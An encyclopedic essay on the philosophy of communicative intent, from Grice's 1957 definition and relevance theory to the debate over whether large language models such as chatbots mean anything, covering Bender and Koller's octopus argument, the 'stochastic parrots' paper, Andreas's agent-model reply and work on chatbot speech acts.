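# Communicative intent in language models and the neutrality of their answers

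## What communicative intent meant before language models, 1957–2019

Communicative intent is the intention to produce an effect in an audience partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The idea comes from the philosophy of language and is central to pragmatics, the study of what people convey when they use words in particular situations. A man who calls out "Careful, ice!" wants a passer-by to slow down, and expects her to do so because she recognises that he is trying to warn her. Philosophers have used the idea to explain what it is for a person to mean something and how people convey more than they say.

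Since about 2020, the idea has also figured in a dispute over large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs produce fluent answers on almost any subject, but researchers disagree over whether any communicative intent lies behind the answers and whether they could mean anything without it. Neutrality is a related practical worry. People who ask a chatbot about a contested matter may want information that favours neither side, yet according to theories of communication, much of what a speaker conveys lies in what she chooses to mention and how she puts it. Most of the concepts in the dispute are decades older than the programs.

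### Grice's definition

The Oxford philosopher H. P. Grice set out the idea in *Meaning* (1957), which begins with two uses of the verb "to mean". "Those spots mean measles" reports a natural sign, so the speaker cannot then add that the patient doesn't have measles. But someone who says "Three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" can add that the bus isn't full, since the conductor may have rung by mistake. We can also conclude from the rings, but not from the spots, that somebody meant something by them, or at least should have.

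Grice wanted an account of this second, "non-natural" meaning, and he first rejected the suggestion that a sign means whatever people have learned to associate with it. Many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, so an onlooker will conclude that they are going to one, but putting on the coat does not mean this in the way that saying it would. He also objected that such a theory could at best explain a sign's standing meaning, not what a particular person means by it on a particular occasion.

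Grice's own proposal starts from what a person means on a particular occasion, and he built it up one condition at a time. He argued that a person can intend to induce a belief in an audience without meaning anything by what he does. If a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner, Grice thought he plainly doesn't mean by this that the owner is guilty. The man must at least intend the detective to recognise his intention. Even that is too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends this. He has openly let her know that John is dead without telling her.

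To find what was missing, Grice compared a photograph with a drawing. In the first case, he shows Mr X a photograph of another man being unduly familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would become suspicious even if he had found the photograph by accident, so his recognition of Grice's intention is more or less irrelevant. In the second case, Grice shows him a drawing of the same scene, and it matters a great deal whether Mr X thinks Grice is passing on information or just doodling. An Open University course text points out that a drawing could equally be a warning or a strange fantasy, and that only the intention behind it determines which. Recognizing that intention helps to produce Mr X's belief, so Grice was willing to say that he had meant something by the drawing.

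The finished definition has three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if she produces it intending

1. that an audience respond in a certain way, for instance by coming to believe something;
2. that the audience recognise that she intends this; and
3. that this recognition be part of the audience's reason for responding that way.

An utterance in this sense need not involve words. A policeman who stops a car by waving means something by the wave, but one who stops it by standing in its way means nothing by it. The word "reason" excludes cases in which recognising the intention merely causes the response. Grice imagined a man who blushed whenever he recognised a particular grunt as a sign that someone wanted him to blush. Grice thought the grunt would not mean anything, because the man could not control his blushing.

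Grice's definition doesn't require speakers to rehearse their intentions, and he disclaimed any wish to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". Although the definition describes a rather elaborate state of mind, the everyday evidence for it is ordinary. We presume that a speaker intends what people normally convey by her words, and when in doubt we look at the context. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

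Critics argued that Grice's definition was both too narrow and too broad, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* collects the standard cases. A student who tells an examiner the date of the Battle of Waterloo does not intend to make the examiner believe it, since the examiner already does. Grice could handle this case by saying that the student intends the examiner to believe that the student knows the date. A harder case is a station employee who announces departures because it is her job and does not care whether anyone believes her. Changing the intended effect does not help if she intends none. Some of Grice's followers treat her announcement as a derivative case, in which the words mean what speakers usually mean by them.

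Other cases satisfy all three clauses without being communication. An employee playing bridge against his boss fakes a smile of pleasure at his good hand. He intends the boss to recognize the smile as fake and infer that the employee wants him to win, but also to believe that the smile was meant to fool him. Communication seems to require that the speaker hide none of the relevant intentions. Philosophers have tried to ensure this either by ruling out hidden intentions or by requiring that both parties know what the speaker is doing and know that the other knows it.

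### What speakers mean and what words mean

Grice's definition concerns speaker meaning, which is what a particular person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. Linguistic meaning is what words and sentences mean in a language, whoever uses them. The two often differ. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" literally asks about an ability, but the speaker nearly always means it as a request.

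Grice took speaker meaning to be more basic than sentence meaning. He suggested that a sentence means what it does because of what people generally intend to bring about by uttering it. This can seem to reverse the order of explanation, since speakers rely on the established meanings of sentences to make themselves understood. The usual reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that the speaker means something because of her intention, and the established sentence is merely her most convenient way of getting that intention across. A harder problem is that nobody has ever uttered most of the sentences of a language, so nobody has intended anything by them. Griceans answer that intentions fix the meanings of the sentences in regular use, and hence of the words in them, and that the words then combine into new sentences. No one has yet worked this answer out in detail.

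Grice himself noticed an awkward case. When a traffic light turns red, the change means that the traffic is to stop, but it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local council, meant this by that particular change. He thought that "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions" remained, and left the matter there. The light gives a meaningful signal with no speaker present, and any intention must belong to the people who set up the system.

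### Conveying something without saying it

In lectures given in 1967 and published in 1975 as *Logic and Conversation*, Grice explained how a speaker can mean more than her words do. He coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it. His explanation rests on a cooperative principle: "Make your conversational contribution such as is required" at that stage by the accepted purpose of the exchange. He expected people in conversation to follow this principle, other things being equal.

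Grice sorted the more specific expectations, or maxims, into four categories. Quantity covers giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Quality covers trying to say what is true, which means a speaker should not say what she believes is false or lacks adequate evidence for. Relation has one maxim, "Be relevant". Manner covers how she says things, which should be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly. Grice saw the same expectations in any joint work. For example, a man who needs four screws while mending a car expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six.

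Speakers do not always follow the maxims. A speaker may break one quietly, which is likely to mislead the hearer. She may openly opt out ("my lips are sealed"), or find that she cannot satisfy one maxim without breaking another. She may also flout a maxim so blatantly that the hearer has to look for an explanation.

Grice's best-known example of flouting is a reference letter. A teacher writes on behalf of a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy, and says only that Mr X's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader can reason that the teacher is willing to cooperate, since he wrote at all, and that he must know more because Mr X is his pupil. The teacher also knows that the reader wants more than this. He must therefore wish to convey something he is reluctant to write down, which makes sense only if he thinks Mr X is no good at philosophy.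 Both statements in the letter may be true, and both are compliments, but the reader infers a damaging judgement from what the teacher left out.

Leaving something out does not always convey a judgement. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other says, "Somewhere in the South of France." Like the letter, this answer gives less information than was called for, but the hearer concludes only that the speaker does not know which town, since a more precise reply would have gone beyond his evidence. The two cases differ in how much the audience thinks the speaker knows.

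Giving too much information can be just as telling. Suppose a speaker is asked whether something is true and replies that it is, that it is certain, and that the evidence is such and such. Grice wrote that if the hearer takes the extra material as deliberate, it can be an oblique way of conveying that the point is somewhat controversial. If the hearer takes it as mere talkativeness, it may still raise a doubt about whether the speaker is as certain as he claims, though the speaker has not implicated that doubt.

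In Grice's general pattern, the hearer reasons that the speaker has said one thing, could not be cooperating unless he also thought another, and knows the hearer can work this out. The speaker therefore intends the hearer to think the second thing, "or is at least willing to allow" it. Willingness is a weaker condition than the intention in the 1957 definition. But the reasoning still depends at every step on what the speaker thinks and knows, so a hearer who is wrong about that can reach a conclusion the speaker never meant.

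### Saying, doing and answering for it

J. L. Austin, another Oxford philosopher, studied what people do with language. In *How To Do Things with Words* (1962), he gave the example of a man who says "Shoot her!" The man utters words with a certain sense and reference, which Austin called a locutionary act. In saying them, he urges or orders someone to shoot, which is an illocutionary act. If he persuades the other person by saying them, he also performs a perlocutionary act, which is defined by its effect. Philosophers now generally use "speech act" for illocutionary acts, such as asserting, promising or advising.

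Austin offered a rough test for separating the act from its effects. A speaker can say "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but not "I convince you that". Warning and arguing are done according to a convention, whereas convincing depends on what happens to the audience. The separation is not complete, because a speaker has not warned an audience that didn't hear the words or didn't take them in the right way. Speech can also have unintended effects, as when someone innocently tells another person what the consequences of an action would be and so deters him from it.

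Even a locutionary act requires more than making the right sounds. In Austin's view, a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from "go" has not uttered the word. Someone who reads out a Latin sentence without understanding it has uttered words, but has not used them with a sense and a reference.

Grice explained communication by speakers' intentions, and Austin later explained speech acts by convention. Philosophers have since had to ask which speech acts depend on intention and which on convention. Rules are enough for some acts, such as checking in poker. A player who says "check" on his turn has checked, even if he meant to bet. Griceans usually reply that such acts belong to special institutions, and that ordinary assertions and requests depend on an intention the audience can recognise.

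Another long tradition, going back to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, defines assertion by the commitment a speaker makes. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides this commitment into two parts. The speaker becomes accountable for the claim, so if it turns out to be false, others may criticise her and her reputation as an informant may suffer. She also becomes responsible for answering challenges by giving reasons or naming her source, or else for taking the claim back. Someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" can answer the question "Is that true?" by saying that he doesn't know, but someone who flatly states that Luca kissed Mara cannot avoid the challenge so easily.

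Marsili adds that to assert something, a speaker must explicitly present it as true, as well as commit to it. By that definition, the writer of the reference letter has asserted that Mr X attends tutorials but not that Mr X is bad at philosophy. Looking only at what the writer asserted would therefore miss the point he most wanted to get across.

### Informing and communicating

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson made the most influential revision of Grice's definition, as part of a psychological account of communication they developed from the 1980s onwards. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) distinguishes the informative intention, which is to inform an audience of something, from the communicative intention, which is to inform the audience of that informative intention.

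In their example, a guest who quietly leaves her empty glass where the host will notice it, hoping he will conclude that she would like another drink, has only an informative intention. If she catches his eye and waves the glass at him, she also has a communicative intention. He has understood her as soon as he recognises what she wants him to think. Whether he believes it depends on how far he trusts her, so she can communicate successfully without persuading him.

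This account lacks Grice's requirement that recognition of the intention help produce the belief. Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, defend the omission by arguing that there is a continuum between showing and telling. If Salome had never seen John the Baptist, the head Herod presents would prove to her that somebody was dead, but she would have to rely on Herod's intention to conclude that it was John. Evidence for a conclusion can come from what the communicator displays, from what her behaviour indicates about her intention, or from both, and Sperber and Wilson want a theory of communication to cover the whole range. Their definition covers more than Grice's does, and more than people would ordinarily call meaning something, as they acknowledge.

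Wilson and Sperber also give up the cooperative principle. They claim instead that anyone who openly tries to attract attention leads the audience to presume that the message is worth the effort of processing. This holds for liars and uncooperative people too. It also better explains how a pointed silence can convey that a person is unwilling to answer. Grice's scheme cannot treat this unwillingness as an implicature, because implicatures depend on the assumption that the speaker is cooperating.

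### Meaning without Grice's intentions

Sperber and Wilson still tie communication to intentions, whereas the American philosopher David Lewis emphasised convention. For Lewis, a language is a function that pairs sentences with meanings. Such a function counts as a community's language, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, if the community has a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. Members utter a sentence only if they believe that what it means is true, and they believe what others tell them. Each has reason to follow the convention because the others do. (Lewis's original 1969 version included only truthfulness, and Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether there was any good reason to add trust.) The account relies on beliefs and expectations, but it does not require a speaker to intend her hearer to recognise an intention. A sentence's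 meaning depends on the practice of the whole population, whatever a single speaker has in mind.

Ruth Millikan moves further from Grice by explaining meaning through function. In her account, the "proper function" of a word or grammatical form is the effect that explains why people keep reproducing it. They keep using "dog" because it has served to call attention to facts about dogs, and the imperative because hearers comply often enough. Millikan argues that in normal circumstances hearers simply come to believe what they are told, without forming any view about the speaker's intentions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the reasoning Grice described occurs only when speakers or hearers inhibit or exploit this automatic process.

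She argues, in part, that Grice's picture is psychologically unrealistic, and studies of children lend this some support. Infants communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but children do not pass the standard tests for understanding false beliefs until they are between three and a half and four. The evidence is disputed, since other experiments suggest that infants are sensitive to what people think well before they can talk. Grice said that he was giving a rational explanation of communication and had never meant to describe the mental processing behind it. That reply protects the theory from objections based on the timing of child development, but makes it less clear what has to be going on in a speaker for them to really have the intentions.

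A more recent challenge, Pavese and Radulescu's *Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, accepts that speakers have intentions but denies that they are the ones Grice specified. Pavese and Radulescu imagine a society in which priests and citizens speak different languages and may not learn each other's. A citizen who has secretly learned the priests' language robs a monastery at night and can't find the underground passage he plans to escape through. When someone approaches in the dark, he utters a string of sounds that he knows means "Where is the access to the library?" in the priests' language and "In what direction is the chapel?" in the citizens'. Both buildings are near the entrance to the passage. If the stranger is a priest, the thief has asked about the library, and a priest who directs him there has not misunderstood. Yet the thief did not intend to ask about the library in particular,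 and he did not want the stranger to recognise his plan to escape.

A Gricean might say that the thief asked both questions, or neither. Pavese and Radulescu find the first reply implausible, because a similar trick with orders would have the speaker issuing contradictory commands. The second reply has to deny that a successful exchange involved a question at all. The Gricean could also say that the thief had a conditional intention, to ask about the library if the stranger is a priest. But the stranger would then attribute to him an unconditional intention that he doesn't have, so "recognise" would have to mean something weaker than it did for Grice. The case counts against Grice's requirement that what a speaker means exactly match what she intends. It still involves meaning with an intention behind it, since the thief is trying to get an answer by being taken to ask a question, and Pavese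 and Radulescu grant that the core of Grice's idea survives their argument.

### How a language model produces text

None of these philosophers had in mind a program that can answer questions in ordinary prose. A language model is an artificial neural network, a large array of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. It handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, developers train the network to estimate how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens before it:

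P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A trained model should, for example, give "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". During training, an algorithm compares the network's estimates with the text that followed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this over a vast number of examples. To generate text, the program picks a probable next token, adds it to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back into the network and repeats.

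Most current models use a design called the transformer. Its distinctive part, the attention mechanism, updates the network's numerical representation of each token based on the other tokens. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a collection of websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words long. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on selected prompts with suitable responses, then using people's rankings of alternative responses to steer it towards answers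 that are helpful, honest and harmless.

Predicting the next token involves no audience and no effect on one, but it doesn't follow that a language model cannot intend to communicate. Millière and Buckner warn against this sort of inference, which they call the redescription fallacy. It leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for something other than prediction, and it treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. A network trained only to predict text may learn to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems. Millière and Buckner accept that the training data and objective plausibly limit what a model can learn, but they argue that researchers often have to study the trained model itself to find out what it has learned.

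## The claim that language models have no communicative intent, 2020–2022

By 2020, researchers and journalists were describing language models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 as "understanding" text. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, thought this was wrong in principle. In their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*, they argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on. The paper won an award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a guide to the debate, the argument grew out of a blog post and a long Twitter dispute in 2018.

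### What an octopus could learn from a telegraph cable

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They write it as a relation,

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i). Each pair joins an expression e to a communicative intent i that a speaker can use it to evoke. To understand an utterance is to get from e back to i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional, or linguistic, meaning s.

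A woman who wants the window open picks a sentence whose conventional meaning suits that intent. Her listener recovers the conventional meaning, then uses what he knows about her and the situation to work out what she wants. Bender and Koller define intent more loosely than Grice does. They count informing, requesting and merely socialising, and they don't require that recognising the intent give the listener a reason to respond. M pairs expressions with intents, but a program learning to predict text sees only the expressions, which is the basis of their argument.

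Bender and Koller illustrate the problem with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will respond to each of A's messages. He has never seen the things they write about, so if someone laid a coconut and a rope in front of him, he couldn't tell which word went with which object.

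The octopus, who is lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. His replies are good enough while she writes about her day, since small talk only needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. The octopus remembers that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" in response to similar words, and he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear later chases her, she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no useful reply. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

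The octopus is an odd stand-in for a language model, because he plainly has intentions. He wants company, and he wants A to take him for B. But he has no way of connecting the words with coconuts and bears. So the story bears on whether he could learn what A and B mean, not on whether a system that learned only from text could have intentions of its own.

Bender and Koller made the same point about learning with the example of a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running. They argued that it would be unfair to ask this model what a program outputs, because nothing in its training connected programs with outputs. Colleagues pointed out that some of the code on GitHub consists of tests, which state the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developers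 had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

They also deny that children learn language from form alone. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German from it, and toddlers build larger vocabularies when adults name what the toddlers are already paying attention to.

Bender and Koller's argument covers fewer systems than people often suppose, because they define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings of text. They exempt systems whose data pair text with pictures or with labels stating how one text relates to another. Modern chatbots have also been through post-training, and people's rankings of their responses carry some information about what readers wanted. This doesn't show that chatbots understand anything, but it means that an argument from form alone cannot rule it out.

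It is also unclear what evidence would count against the argument. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But they also considered programs that learn to translate without seeing any translated sentences, and wrote that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about success on almost any other task.

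### The parrot and the sign

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) turned from what a model can learn to what its output is based on. It argued that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent", or in a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to share them. The paper described a language model as stringing together forms it has seen, according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". It called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning random but governed by probabilities.

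"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a model's text seems coherent because readers interpret it the way they interpret human writing. People understand one another by working out what the other person believes and intends. They do this even with an unknown author, forming a rough picture of who wrote the words and what that person takes for granted. One example in the paper is a series of questions and answers that GPT-3 generated about a Russian mercenary group, including its leader's military career. It is hard to read this without picturing someone who knows the subject and wants to share that knowledge.

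The claim about training data is too strong. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the passage, points out that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with readers. Salvaggio instead says that the data contain the words but not the intentions that produced them. This leaves open whether a model could infer the intentions from the words.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues anticipated another objection, that developers who steer a model towards a chosen style or topic might seem to be giving it something to communicate. They proposed asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That is a good question to ask about a chatbot, but accountability and intent don't always occur together. An anonymous liar intends to be believed but is accountable to nobody. Air Canada had to honour a fare policy that its chatbot had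 made up, though this hardly shows that the chatbot intended anything.

Bender later compared language models with simpler artefacts in her slides for *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* (2024), which begin with a sign that reads "Dogs must be carried". The sign is a piece of metal with no intent of its own, but it represents the intent of whoever put it up. Readers rely on that intent to conclude that people without dogs need not find one. A calculator, she suggests, probably represents its makers' intent to give accurate answers according to a system of rules. A program for booking flights can ask for a destination because its designers wanted that information.

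The link weakens as the program's output becomes more open-ended. The only intent Bender finds behind ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, is to output engaging text that stays on topic, which she calls "tenuous" and too far from what the words mean. A language model is even harder to treat like the sign, because whoever ordered the sign chose its four words, while a developer has usually never seen the sentence a model produces. The developer's general aim, to keep users engaged or to be helpful, does not explain why the answer makes one claim rather than another.

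### Andreas's reply: predicting text by predicting its author

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, claims that language models of the time, in predicting the next word, sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. He also claims that these representations then influence what the model writes, in the way a person's intentions influence what she writes.

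The argument starts from how the training text came about. Andreas simplifies this into three steps:

1. (B, D) ~ p_agent: pick an author, with beliefs B and desires D.
2. I ~ p_intention(· | B, D): the author forms a communicative intention I that fits them.
3. U ~ p_utterance(· | I): the author expresses it in an utterance U.

The model is trained only on the utterances, U. But utterances by the same author tend to be consistent with each other because the same beliefs and desires lie behind them, so a model that can infer something about the author will make better predictions. Andreas's answer to the objection that the training data doesn't include intentions is therefore that nobody has to label them. Bender and Koller had called it "hopeless" to reconstruct intents from forms alone.

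Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia in which each article has a single imaginary author. Some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, without labelling their authors. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for the first type, it generated propositions of that type 89% of the time. However, an author here is little more than a list of propositions, so the experiment can't distinguish inferring the author from recognising the kind of document.

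The evidence from real text is messier. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and setting its value high or low made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In another study, researchers edited a model's representation of a laboratory beaker from full to empty, after which the model never generated an instruction to pour it out.

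The same mechanism would explain why a model can answer one question differently depending on what comes before it. Suppose the question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the popular answer, yes, is wrong. Imagine that careful authors get such questions right 90% of the time and careless ones 20%. An ideal predictor would weigh the two:

P(right answer | text so far) = P(careful | text so far) × 0.9 + P(careless | text so far) × 0.2

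If the text so far gives no clue about its author and the two kinds of author are equally common, the probability of a right answer is 55%. After several paragraphs of well-sourced medical writing, the predictor might assign a 90% chance to a careful author, which raises the probability of a right answer to 83%. After a rant about secret cures, it might assign a 10% chance, which lowers that probability to 27%. The predictor has the same information about knuckles in all three cases. These numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly.

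Stephanie Lin and colleagues had run a real experiment of this kind, which Andreas uses as evidence. They asked a model questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With a standard prompt, about 38% of its answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had deliberated carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither prompt gave any information about the test questions. The professor prompt explicitly described the author as wanting to be truthful, so the model might have improved by following an instruction. The drop after the conspiracy theories is better evidence that a model picks up an author's habits from the text itself.

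Andreas also reports failures. Even with the professor in the prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong. In another example, a narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and a model continued the sentence by saying she always made it for them as a child. The continuation is grammatical, but no author with a consistent story would have written it.

### Representing an intention without having it

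A biographer who finds an unfinished love letter might write an ending for it out of curiosity. She works out what its writer wanted the recipient to feel, and this shapes what she adds. Both of Andreas's claims are true of her, yet she isn't trying to win anyone's love. So a representation of someone's intention can guide a text without being the intention of the person or system producing it.

Andreas accepts this about the artificial encyclopedia. He writes that the network as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with communicative intent, because it contradicts itself from one sample to the next. The beliefs belong to the various authors it imitates. A person ordinarily has something to say and then finds words for it, whereas a base model starts without a commitment to any author's beliefs. If it happens to generate "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", it must then continue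 as someone who believes they are.

The representations also contain less than Grice's definition requires. The unit in the Amazon network encodes an attitude to a product. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the network represents a reader, let alone an effect achieved through the reader's recognising an intention. Andreas claims only that models, in some contexts, have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's planning software has them. He proposes using the models as building blocks for systems that communicate intentionally.

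Still, the reply weakens the 2021 passage if the passage means that representations of intentions play no part in producing a model's text, because the experiments are evidence against that claim. They do not refute the narrower claim that the model itself is not trying to tell the reader anything. Post-training makes the question of intent harder because it gets a model to write as the same assistant in nearly every conversation. Researchers have since looked inside models for signs of what that assistant intends.

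### Whether people meet the standard

Some philosophers reject the comparison with human speakers used to deny that language models have communicative intent. They think it relies on a strong Gricean account of linguistic competence that evidence about people has undermined. Millikan had made much the same objection to Grice. If ordinary human conversation doesn't require elaborate intentions about intentions, then lacking them cannot be what distinguishes models from people. A fair comparison of the two architectures may then leave no good reason to deny that models have communicative intentions.

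Piwek, in *Conversational large language models are speakers*, adds that the intentions people report are typically rationalisations after the fact, and asks whether we can be sure that training isn't giving machines implicit intentions. We can't be sure, but that doesn't show that it is. Lowering the standard for intention removes one argument against intent in models. Anyone who thinks models have intent must still say what the simpler kind of intention is and find it in them.

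Bender has often faced a cruder version of this objection, that people are just stochastic parrots too. In her 2024 slides she calls it dehumanising, since those who make it surely experience their own agency when they speak. She answers it more directly in an interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), where she says that people always experience form and meaning together in a language they know, while a language model has only form. That is a fair reply to someone who says people merely predict the next word. It doesn't answer more careful critics, who accept that people mean things but ask how much intention this requires.

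In *Do Language Models Communicate?*, Perez Leon (2024) argues that communication may involve intent but does not require it, because intent is often absent or unreliable even between people. Drawing on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, she treats understanding as a best guess or best interpretation, and concludes that language models could be said to communicate and understand. She also objects that communication can be about unreal worlds, but Bender and Koller had already allowed for this in 2020, writing that an intent may concern a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind.

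Much of this disagreement is about the word "communicate". Perez Leon can accept that a model intends nothing and still say that it communicates, whereas Bender would say that the reader supplies all the meaning. Gvoždiak (2025) thinks that Gricean theories, which explain meaning through speakers' intentions, rest on assumptions specific to humans and suit predictive systems badly. But many philosophers think words need intent to mean anything at all, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue on those grounds that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning.

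### What Bender and her critics have said since

Bender has not softened her view as models have improved. In the interview she recalled that she and her co-authors on the parrot paper had felt on "thin ice" in late 2020, because most language models were then components of larger systems, such as transcription software, and few people used them to generate text. Now people go to them for information. She also said the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which undoubtedly has an inner life of some kind.

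Emily Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that a model's correct output is correct "just by chance" and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball, The Student Life reported in *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. Taken literally, this is wrong, because adding a paragraph about a careful professor to the prompt can make a model's answers more truthful but would not change a Magic 8 ball's. In the interview, she made the narrower point that the system is always working out a likely next word, whether or not the result is true.

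Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, apply the same view to everyday vocabulary. They recommend "output" instead of "answer" and "conversation simulator" instead of "chatbot", and they prefer to say that people "input" text to a program rather than ask it something. This puts responsibility back on the people who build and use the software. But anyone who adopts this vocabulary to discuss communicative intent has already accepted one side's conclusion.

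The critics disagree about how much of the original claim is correct. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges calls the idea that models operate without reference to meaning either irrelevant or completely wrong. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post, concludes that the critique has been refuted under some interpretations but is still valid under others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition.

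Salvaggio, who is more sympathetic, defends the passage by arguing that the model has no message of its own and that its text mediates the intent of the company that built it. Salvaggio has most trouble with the claim that the text is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Even if the model has not thought about the reader, someone has, because companies use people's judgements of responses to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

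## Whether chatbots perform speech acts, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon exchanging messages with a program that called itself "I". Post-training had taught it to answer users rather than just continue their text, to give reasons when asked and to apologise when corrected. Philosophers who had been arguing over whether such a program could learn what words mean began to ask which speech acts, if any, it performs.

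Suppose a user describes a changing mole and a chatbot replies, "You should see a doctor about that." This would be advice if a friend said it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots perform speech acts too. They discuss assertion, but their reasons also apply to advice. First, people would use chatbots less if the output were not informative often enough, so being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Second, chatbots switch between recognisable modes. The same program can recommend a doctor, ask a question or write a story, and people object to falsehoods in its recommendations but not in its stories. Third, a chatbot behaves much like someone who stands by her words. It can explain why a changing mole is worth checking, and will usually withdraw the recommendation if the user says that a dermatologist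 looked at the mole yesterday.

### Who is giving the advice

Who is speaking partly determines what the user can conclude from the reply. If a friend who knows about moles tells her to see a doctor, she has some reason to worry. If a company has trained its chatbot to recommend a doctor for every symptom, she learns nothing about the mole from the reply. The speaker could be the model, a character the model plays, the company or the user herself, or there could be no speaker at all.

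Perhaps nobody has said anything to the user, just as ants whose tracks happened to spell out a sentence would not have said anything. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has a more developed version of this view, which Williams and Bayne call fictionalism. He holds that people who talk to chatbots are playing make-believe with the chatbot as a prop, much as children use a cardboard box as a fire engine. This explains why the exchange feels like a conversation without assuming that the machine can converse. But the user isn't pretending when she rings the surgery. Williams and Bayne also object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop.

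If the model is the speaker, it is unclear what "the model" is. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, rules out the abstract design, such as GPT-4, because abstract things don't cause anything. He settles for a physical copy running on a server, though he thinks there may be a case for counting only that copy's short-lived activity during a single chat. Neither is much like a human adviser, whom the user could hold to her word a week later. The copy may be serving many other people at the same time, and the conversation doesn't change its weights.

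Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot is best described as playing a character. They illustrated this with a game of twenty questions, in which a person normally picks an object and sticks to it. A model may not have picked one, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it can name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that the model maintains a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation continues.

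On their account, the network plays the part of a helpful assistant, and the assistant recommends the doctor. An actor who plays a doctor on stage does not advise the audience, because everyone knows that the lines belong to the play. But a call-centre worker who uses a made-up name and a company-approved personality still informs callers. So the assistant's advice isn't necessarily pretend just because the assistant is a character. That depends on whether the thing playing the part can give advice at all.

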